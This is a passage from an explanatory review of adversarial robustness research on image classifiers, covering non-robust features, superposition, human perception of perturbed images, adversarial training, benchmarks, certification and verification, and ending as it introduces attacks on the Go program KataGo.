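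Ilyas and colleagues worked this out exactly for two Gaussian clouds that may be stretched in some directions. The most accurate classifier measures distance in standard deviations, so it relies heavily on directions in which the data hardly vary. The adversary's limit is in ordinary units. Where the standard deviation is 0.1, a change of 0.1 is small by the adversary's measure and large by the classifier's. Training against the adversary makes the classifier behave as if a direction with variance s had a larger variance:

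- s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

Here c grows with the adversary's strength. If c is 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137 and a variance of 1 becomes 1.19. The classifier therefore relies on the narrow direction about one-fourteenth as much, but on the wide direction only about 16% less.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which hardly anything else could help:

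1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns each class a different one.
3. Alter the image very slightly so that the classifier gives the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture that plainly shows a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
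6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network had seen only labels that looked wrong to people, yet it did far better than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

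The fixed rule is the harder test. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will call real dogs cats and score about zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it learned a good deal from the alterations instead, and what it learned also holds for untouched photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

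This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both would have learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these images.

### Objections

Three replies appeared together in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He tested this with a simple classifier limited to ten features he had shown to be robust. Trained on the random-target images, it scored 23.5% on real photographs, so these traces probably explain part of the 63.3%. When trained on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection doesn't apply to the harder test.

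Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. He trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, ran it on the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these scored 49.7% on real test images. Wallace explains that a trained model's mistakes carry information about the model. For example, if it labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network can learn from this that green backgrounds indicate frogs. In another experiment, he trained a network on pictures of clothes labelled with a digit classifier's answers, and it recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

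In the third reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) went further by constructing attacks that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still give the right answer. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored only 2.5% on real photographs because it had learned from the visible content instead of the perturbations.

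Nakkiran's result also helps to answer Wallace. In both experiments the labels came from a trained model's wrong answers, but a new network learned from only some of them, so the content of the alteration matters. The original team made this point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They added that they had claimed that fixing a network's individual faults will not be enough as long as it relies on fragile patterns, and had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

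Faults alone can make a network fragile, though. Nakkiran generated slightly noisy pictures that were all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, and gave one in ten the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The data contained no fragile pattern, and the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

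The method in the relabelling experiment could also be used for sabotage. Nakkiran pointed out that someone who could invisibly alter every CIFAR-10 training image, without changing the labels, could make the trained network predict a chosen wrong class about 44% of the time.

### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks exploit patterns in the data and how many exploit quirks of a single network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. A change that exploits a pattern in the data should affect all five networks, while one that exploits a quirk should affect only the network attacked. They used several thresholds for counting an attack as exploiting a quirk, or "bug". The figures below use the loosest, under which the other networks' answers shift by less than a tenth of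 the usual difference between the two classes.

When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs. When the limit was 8 levels, 0.2% were. Bugs therefore matter mainly when the attacker can make only small changes. An attacker who can make larger changes nearly always manipulates something that the networks have in common. Crawford and colleagues warn that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of attack.

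Attacks built not to transfer were also easier to undo. After the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the network classified 86% of these images correctly again, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label.

But a pattern that many networks share isn't necessarily a real property of cats or dogs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made CIFAR-10 images that contained mainly the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. They then trained new networks on these images by methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise from it. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier could use what the new networks had learned. With at least one method, accuracy was only 31% of what the same method achieved with ordinary images. For images containing robust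 features, that figure never fell below 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

Their attack results fit this. Adversarial examples transferred well between three different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. The location of these errors seems to depend more on the training objective than on the network's design.

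### Linearity and interference

The oldest of these explanations, proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with each weight either 0.01 or -0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by 0.017. Linearity explains why an attack is so much more effective than noise and why following the gradient finds one so easily. It doesn't explain why some linear models are robust, such as the one that separates black pictures from white ones.

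A newer account is more specific about which directions are sensitive. Networks appear to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions to put them in, an arrangement called *superposition*. If each concept is a direction in the network's internal space and there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. Let aᵢ be the strength of concept i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The network's reading of concept j is:

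- aⱼ + the sum over all other concepts i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the sum of what other active concepts add to a concept's reading because they overlap with it. It is usually small because an ordinary input activates few concepts at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 1,000 concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.01 raises the reading for "cat" by 1, even when the picture contains no cat.

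Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with an artificial task. Each input contains numerical evidence for several classes. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could check that an attack had left it unchanged. The evidence had to pass through a network layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They predicted the best attack from the angles between the class directions, and the attacks found by search pointed in almost the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

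The same study also found that attacks can transfer between networks because the networks arrange the classes similarly. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different starting points learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to appear together in a fixed circular order, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

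The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer near the end of a network for CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also made the picture less like a horse and more like a ship. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy compared with 89%. Networks with plenty of room in this layer are still easy to fool, so interference between the final classes can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. Interference between concepts in earlier layers might be, but nobody has a list of the concepts in those layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for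 vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think the primary cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made networks pack in fewer. For a full-sized image network, they had to measure superposition indirectly with a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates a layer's activity using a few features at a time from a long list. The approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a weaker one-step attack hardly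 changed it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary superposition directly in the large network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

### What the accounts predict

The accounts differ most in what they predict for larger networks. If interference is the problem, a network with more room for the same features should be harder to attack. This holds in the artificial task, but a real network might fill the extra room with more features. Gorton and Lewis therefore expect a trade-off, because reducing superposition also reduces capacity. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, size alone shouldn't help, because a fragile pattern that predicts the label improves a large network's predictions just as much. If linearity is the cause, size shouldn't help unless the larger network is also less linear. None of the experiments above settles this for image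 classifiers. The narrow-layer experiment comes closest, but it changed the width of only one layer and measured the structure of attacks more than their success.

If networks err because they rely on fragile patterns, training them on data in which those patterns are useless should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried to create such data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's internal response to it matched the network's response to the training image. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a classifier with some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new classifier was right on 42% of images under changes of 3 brightness levels, compared with 4% for an ordinary one. At 8 levels it was right on only 2%, while the adversarially trained network was right on 62%. The new classifier still used fragile patterns.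 Crawford and colleagues conclude that a data set can't determine how a network processes it.

Both leading accounts predict that networks with different architectures will share weaknesses if they are trained on the same data. They do, so this result doesn't favor either account. The poor transfer between training methods is harder to explain if non-robust features belong to the data alone. The interference account could explain it if each method arranges concepts differently, but the experiments with different starting points didn't test that.

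The clearest way to test the role of the training reward is to change it. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves for one kind of artificial data that ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest change that would manipulate the patterns a network relied on. This change averaged about 3 brightness levels for an ordinary network and 13 for an adversarially trained one. For pictures of house numbers, it rose from 5 to 11. Another training method, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own parameters, greatly reduced the number of bugs but did not affect the size of the smallest manipulating change.

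The two networks had the same design and the same original images, so a fourfold difference is strong evidence that much of the ordinary network's weakness comes from its training. But with changes of 16 levels, the adversarially trained network was still right only 14% of the time, and it had lost six percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

Robust networks also fail in ways that make more sense to people. If a program alters an image until an ordinary network responds as it would to a truck, the result still looks like the original with some noise. When Crawford and colleagues did this with an adversarially trained network, the altered images began to resemble the target class. Li and colleagues show pictures that started as pure noise and gained recognisable edges and colours in the same way. In both cases the researchers described sample images and did not test viewers, and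 the changes could exceed the few brightness levels allowed in an ordinary attack.

### Are people robust?

People easily recognise photographs despite changes that make a network misclassify them. Many researchers, including Pal and colleagues, take this as evidence that robust classification is possible. The argument is partly circular for photographs, because the correct answer is what attentive people say the picture shows, so people who have time to look are right almost by definition. Go is a better test because its rules decide who wins, and amateurs have beaten the programs that exploit weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

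*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that image changes designed to fool networks push people in the same direction when they see a picture only briefly. In one test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, and the alteration made them more likely to pick the attacker's class. Poorer image quality alone would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

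Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, extended this to unlimited viewing. They first showed each image briefly, then a moving pattern that interrupted perception. The 38 participants chose between two classes for images in which the alteration changed each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels. They made more mistakes than when the same alteration was upside down, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the alteration upright and 8.9% with it upside down. Changes this large may work partly by hiding important details.

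The later experiments avoided that problem with changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In each, about 390 people saw two versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and chose which looked more like a given class. They could be asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. If the changes had no effect on people, they would pick the attacker's version half the time. They picked it about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than that in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in two others. In tests like the omelette one, with changes of 2 levels, people picked the attacker's version 52% of the time, while a network that the attackers had not used to design the changes picked it 85.3% of the time.

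The effect is reliable but very small. No participant mistook an omelette for a cat, and participants made few errors when naming what a single picture showed, even at 16 levels. The side-by-side method also removes the evidence people normally rely on, because both versions show the same object.

Studies with stranger images disagree about how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell how a machine would label patterns resembling television static, collages and distorted objects. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement varied greatly from person to person and from image to image, and that it fell nearly to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. People had apparently been making educated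 guesses from superficial cues such as colour.

These results show how people respond to attacks designed for something else. An attacker with full access to a network can follow the slope of its score, but nobody can do that with a person's brain. Networks also look much sturdier against attacks that weren't designed for them. Nakkiran's standard attack worked only about half as often on a second network of the same design, and attacks transferred poorly between training methods. People learn by yet another method. The 52% is therefore a lower limit on human weakness, and an attack computed from a good model of human vision could be much more effective.

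Veerabadran and colleagues describe one experiment that came closer to such an attack. In 2020 Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate neurons in the part of a macaque's brain that responds to faces, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted. But the alterations were easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show that people can be fooled by changes as small as those that fool networks.

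## How far have training and certification made image classifiers robust?

If a network's weaknesses come largely from what its training rewards, one remedy is adversarial training, which rewards correct answers on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, it has raised accuracy against a standard set of attacks from zero to 74%. Other methods can prove that no permitted change to a particular image will alter the network's answer, but the proofs cover only certain kinds of change and don't show that the answer is correct.

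### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the highest loss an adversary can cause on each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

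- minimum over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [maximum over δ in S of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ for the network with those weights, δ for a change to the image and S for the set of permitted changes. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training procedure searches for a damaging change by following the slope of the loss. One training step in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments went roughly as follows:

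1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and add a random permitted change to each.
2. For every pixel value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value 2 brightness levels in that direction.
4. If a value is now more than 8 levels from where it started, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each image has had ten moves.
6. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered images.

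The next batch needs a new search because the updated weights have different weak points. The ten moves make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The researchers also gave the unaltered images some weight in training, to limit the loss of accuracy on them.

The search in steps 2 to 5 can miss the worst change, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the true maximum is low. Early adversarial training used a single large move per image. The resulting networks resisted single-move attacks, so attackers switched to several smaller moves.

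Even a perfect search would cover only the changes in S. Another common limit caps the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A cap of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the 8-level limit forbids. The 8-level limit allows an attacker to change all 3,072 values at once, for a total change of 1.74, which exceeds the cap. Training a network against one of these adversaries therefore leaves out much of what the other can do. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that adversarial training usually protects only against restricted types of adversary.

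Training against one kind of change can make a network worse at handling another. The documentation of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network got 74.4% of them right, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the many types of blur, noise and weather in the same collection, but an adversary would choose the fog. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When they counted the worst result over all the attacks, accuracy was below random guessing.

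### Why defences kept failing

Many other defences looked successful when published but failed soon afterwards. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a "game of cat-and-mouse" in which each defence countered the latest attack until a new attack defeated it. For instance, *defensive distillation*, a response to the multi-step attacks, trained a network to imitate another network's probabilities, but it failed too.

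Defences often failed because they made errors harder to find without removing them. For example, a program might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so an attack can't use the slope to choose its changes. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can calculate the slope as if the rounding were not there and use that instead. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that defences of this type gave a false sense of security. By 2020 many researchers were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke many of those defences with better attacks.

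This history led to standard tests. *AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four different attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. The RobustBench documentation shows why several attacks are better than one. In its example, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 46 of 50 unaltered images. A basic multi-step attack reduced that to 29, which suggests a robust accuracy of 58%. An attack from AutoAttack reduced it to 27, and adding another reduced it to 26, or 52%. Every such figure is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

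RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep defences from scoring well merely by obstructing the attack's search, it excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that add randomness when classifying, or that run an optimisation on each image. Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to attack the listed models in new ways, and will list the lowest accuracy anyone finds.

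### Current scores

These are the best entries on the leaderboard, with an ordinary network for comparison:

| Images | Permitted change to each pixel value | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | Most robust | 75.22% | 42.66% |
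| ImageNet | 4 levels | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of ten. The robust ImageNet classifier is also more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images, but only because the ordinary one has an older and much smaller design. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended classifiers are close to 100% accurate on unaltered images.

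The leaderboard's top entries date from 2023 and 2024, and progress seems to have slowed since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) still used its classifiers as examples of the state of the art. The strongest correctly classified 79.7% of a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training has made image classifiers more robust, and the improvement has survived years of attempts to break it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. But even at 73.71% accuracy, the attack succeeds on more than one image in four, so an attacker who can choose among ten random images has a 95% chance of finding at least one that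 works.

### Would more data and computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the same method could go. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more for each data set. They trained eight networks, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on data sets of different sizes and quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack, which for perfectly realistic generated images becomes:

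- loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data set grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. The researchers estimated that this remaining loss corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack.

Even getting close to that limit looks impractical. The researchers estimate that it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network, which holds the CIFAR-10 record in the table, took more than 10²¹ operations and 300 million distinct generated images. The estimate extends their formula to up to a billion times the computation used in any of their experiments, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. It also assumes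 the same network design and training method, and better methods can greatly reduce the computation needed. The researchers themselves beat the previous record by about one percentage point, with the same amount of computation, by training a network with less than a third of the parameters on more data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training.

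To find out what the 90% limit meant, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. They were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted limit for networks.

Some of the altered images no longer showed the labelled object. In one, the attack had changed a horse enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because too few of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4, an AI model given the same task) could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy of people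 from 90.46% to 96.46%.

Part of the gap comes from a flaw in the test. In 32-by-32-pixel images, changing brightness by 8 levels is sometimes enough to turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another, particularly when the attack targets a robust network. But this flaw doesn't explain most of the gap. The human baseline is also rough, because it comes from only three people, who knew the purpose of the study and faced attacks designed to fool a network rather than people.

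Reznik and colleagues tested robust classifiers on generated images rather than slightly altered photographs. They took pairs of classifiers and searched an image generator's output for pictures that one classifier confidently called, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures. A participant's choice matched the majority choice of the others about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed around it.

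That last result was partly built into the test. The two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, so exactly one matched each choice and their average had to be 50%. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Adversarial training makes a network's answers more stable near photographs, but an adversary who can create a picture from scratch can still find many errors elsewhere.

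### Certificates from random noise

A robust accuracy from AutoAttack depends on how good the attacks are. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change to a given input alters the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The easiest one to obtain for a large network comes from *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote:

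1. Make many copies of the image and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy with an ordinary network, preferably one trained on noisy images.
3. Answer with the most common class.
4. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this class, and use a cautious lower limit for it.

With two classes, the vote can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than:

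- radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the most common class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary between answers. Here a flat boundary is the worst case. If 99% of an image's noisy copies start on one side of it, the image is 1.16 away from it, and the vote changes only when the attacker has moved the image to the boundary, with half of the copies on each side. For any other shape of boundary, an image that starts with 99% of its copies getting the same answer can move at least as far before that answer loses the majority.

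The guarantee applies to the vote, so the underlying network may still misclassify images very close to the original. The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody knows p exactly. If 100 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. A thousand times as much computation therefore gives about two and a half times the radius, although separate processors can classify the copies at the same time.

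The radius limits the total change, so it gives weak protection against an adversary who may alter every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 guarantees that changing all the values at once by up to 5 brightness levels won't alter the classification. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values, and the same radius doesn't cover a change of one level to all of them. Certifying the 4-level change in the table would take a radius of 6.1. With σ = 0.5, that would require fewer than one noisy copy in 10³³ to disagree with the majority, and no feasible number of copies could establish that. More noise would increase the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise.

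Smoothing can also introduce errors. In an example from Głuch and Urbanke, inputs are points in two discs of radius 1 with centres 4 apart, and the correct answer is "minus" in the left disc and "plus" in the right. The original classifier says "minus" inside the left disc and "plus" everywhere else, so it makes no errors. But if σ is 1.5, only 20% of the noisy copies of the left disc's central point stay inside the disc. The vote for that point is "plus", as it is for every other point, so the smoothed classifier gets half of all inputs wrong. Głuch and Urbanke prove that each error of the original classifier can cause only a limited number of new ones if the method instead divides the space into small cells at random and takes the vote among real inputs in the same cell.

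### Checking a network by calculation

*Verification* analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of testing it on sample inputs. Given enough time, an exact verifier will either prove that no permitted change alters the answer or find one that does. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially. If 50 rectified linear units could each output either zero or a positive number, depending on the permitted change, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations to check, or about a quadrillion. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which makes a method that is fast in every case very unlikely.

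Bounding methods are faster but may fail to reach a conclusion. The simplest one calculates a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before it. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The ranges can be much too wide, because the method doesn't track how units are related. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network subtracts it from itself. The result is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer.

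Better methods bound each unit by linear functions of the input, so that the two copies in this example cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one. Splitting the pixel's range in half, for instance, would narrow the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. This combination, called *branch and bound*, is exact if it runs for long enough. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on it. The winner settled 2,575 problems in the main part of that contest, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

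The tighter the bounds must be, the smaller the network a verifier can handle. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, say that linear bounds work for networks with millions of units, while a tighter method called semidefinite relaxation is impractical above about 10,000. Linear bounds are particularly loose when the limit is on the total change to an image. The permitted images then form a ball, but the usual methods enclose it in a box whose corners, for a CIFAR-10 image, are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues' method follows the ball's shape more closely through the layers. On five networks for digits and CIFAR-10, it raised the share of images with a certificate by 17% to 57.5%.

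The contest's image problems show more concretely what is feasible. For CIFAR-100, they included networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10, they included two small versions of the *transformer*, a design common in current AI systems. The organisers of that problem cut the models down to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the models classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The permitted change was one brightness level. In another problem, a camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it was included to test the limits of the tools.

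Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have tight bounds. They can also limit how fast its score changes as the input changes. If the score can't change by more than 1 per unit of change in the input and is 0.5 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. This guarantee is quick to check, but the limit restricts the network's design. More data helps these networks too, although in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) each doubling of the data improved certified accuracy less than the one before.

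Verification is much more powerful for small networks that control machines. One set of problems in the contest used networks with 300 units and five inputs that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of the original checks on these networks took days, but the contest allowed about two minutes for each. Another set required proofs that hold in every state of a controlled system with two to six variables. Unlike in photograph recognition, engineers can write down what a safe controller must do in each state, so a proof can cover all inputs rather than only those near a few examples.

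A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. In the main part of the contest, 62 results were wrong or unsupported, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling. Some counterexamples caused a network to err on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

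### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within some distance, not that the answer is right. In the example with two discs, the smoothed classifier labels the centre of the left disc "plus" and certifies this wrong answer to a radius of about 1.27. Cullen and colleagues also describe a useless classifier that still gets a certificate for every image, because it gives the same class to 75% of the noisy copies of any image.

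An altered image can have a certificate as well. If an attacker moves a picture of a dog far enough into the region that the model labels "cat", the certificate will guarantee that small further changes leave the answer as "cat". Research papers avoid this problem by counting only certificates for correct answers, but this requires the correct labels, which someone using the classifier doesn't have.

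The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring change. Moving a finely striped picture one pixel to the side can change many pixel values by their full range, although people would hardly notice. Rotating a picture has a similar effect. An attacker can use a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. Even for the kind it does cover, many certificates apply to too small a range to rule out every invisible change.

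For some images the method gives no certificate, because the classifier's answers on the noisy copies may be too evenly divided or the verifier may run out of time. The system must then reject the image, send it to a person or accept an answer without a guarantee. An attacker who wants to cause delay can deliberately submit such images. Cullen and colleagues found that attackers who can see the certificates can search more easily, because they learn how much they have to change an image. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

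They also accept the reply that a partial guarantee still makes a model more secure, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other precautions. The paper gives no case in which a certificate had this effect.

Suppose a system receives an image with a certificate of radius 1, and the attacker could not have changed it by more than 1. The original image must then lie within the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer. Any error is therefore one the model would have made without the attack. To succeed, the attacker has to make a larger change, use a different kind of change, start from an image that the model already gets wrong, or prevent the image from being certified and exploit whatever the system does next.

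How much certification helps depends on what real attackers can do. A thief who can show a stolen phone any picture has no original image to stay close to, so the certificate doesn't hinder him. Where attackers do have to stay close to an original, a company could send every image without a certificate to human reviewers. An attacker would then have to fool the reviewers as well, or send more images than they can check.

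## Does superhuman skill protect a Go program from an adversary?

Programs that play the board game Go are far better than people, so we can use them to test whether superhuman skill brings robustness. Image classifiers don't allow this test, because the best of them are only about as good as people at naming what a picture shows. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

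Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, list several reasons to expect a Go program to be unusually robust. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules determine who wins. Unlike a classifier in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a player can become harder to exploit without getting worse against ordinary opponents. The program's training also consists entirely of playing to beat an opponent. It still makes errors, since Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and perfect play is out of reach. It was unclear whether an attacker with realistic resources could find those errors and steer the program into them.

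### How KataGo chooses a move

The strongest open-source Go program is KataGo, which David Wu created and volunteers help to train. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and how likely each player is to win. KataGo improves on these estimates with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which works roughly as follows:

1. From the current position, follow promising moves until they lead to a position the search has not yet examined.
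2. Run the network on that position.
3. Use the result to update the average estimate for every move on the path.
4. Repeat for a set number of *visits*, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

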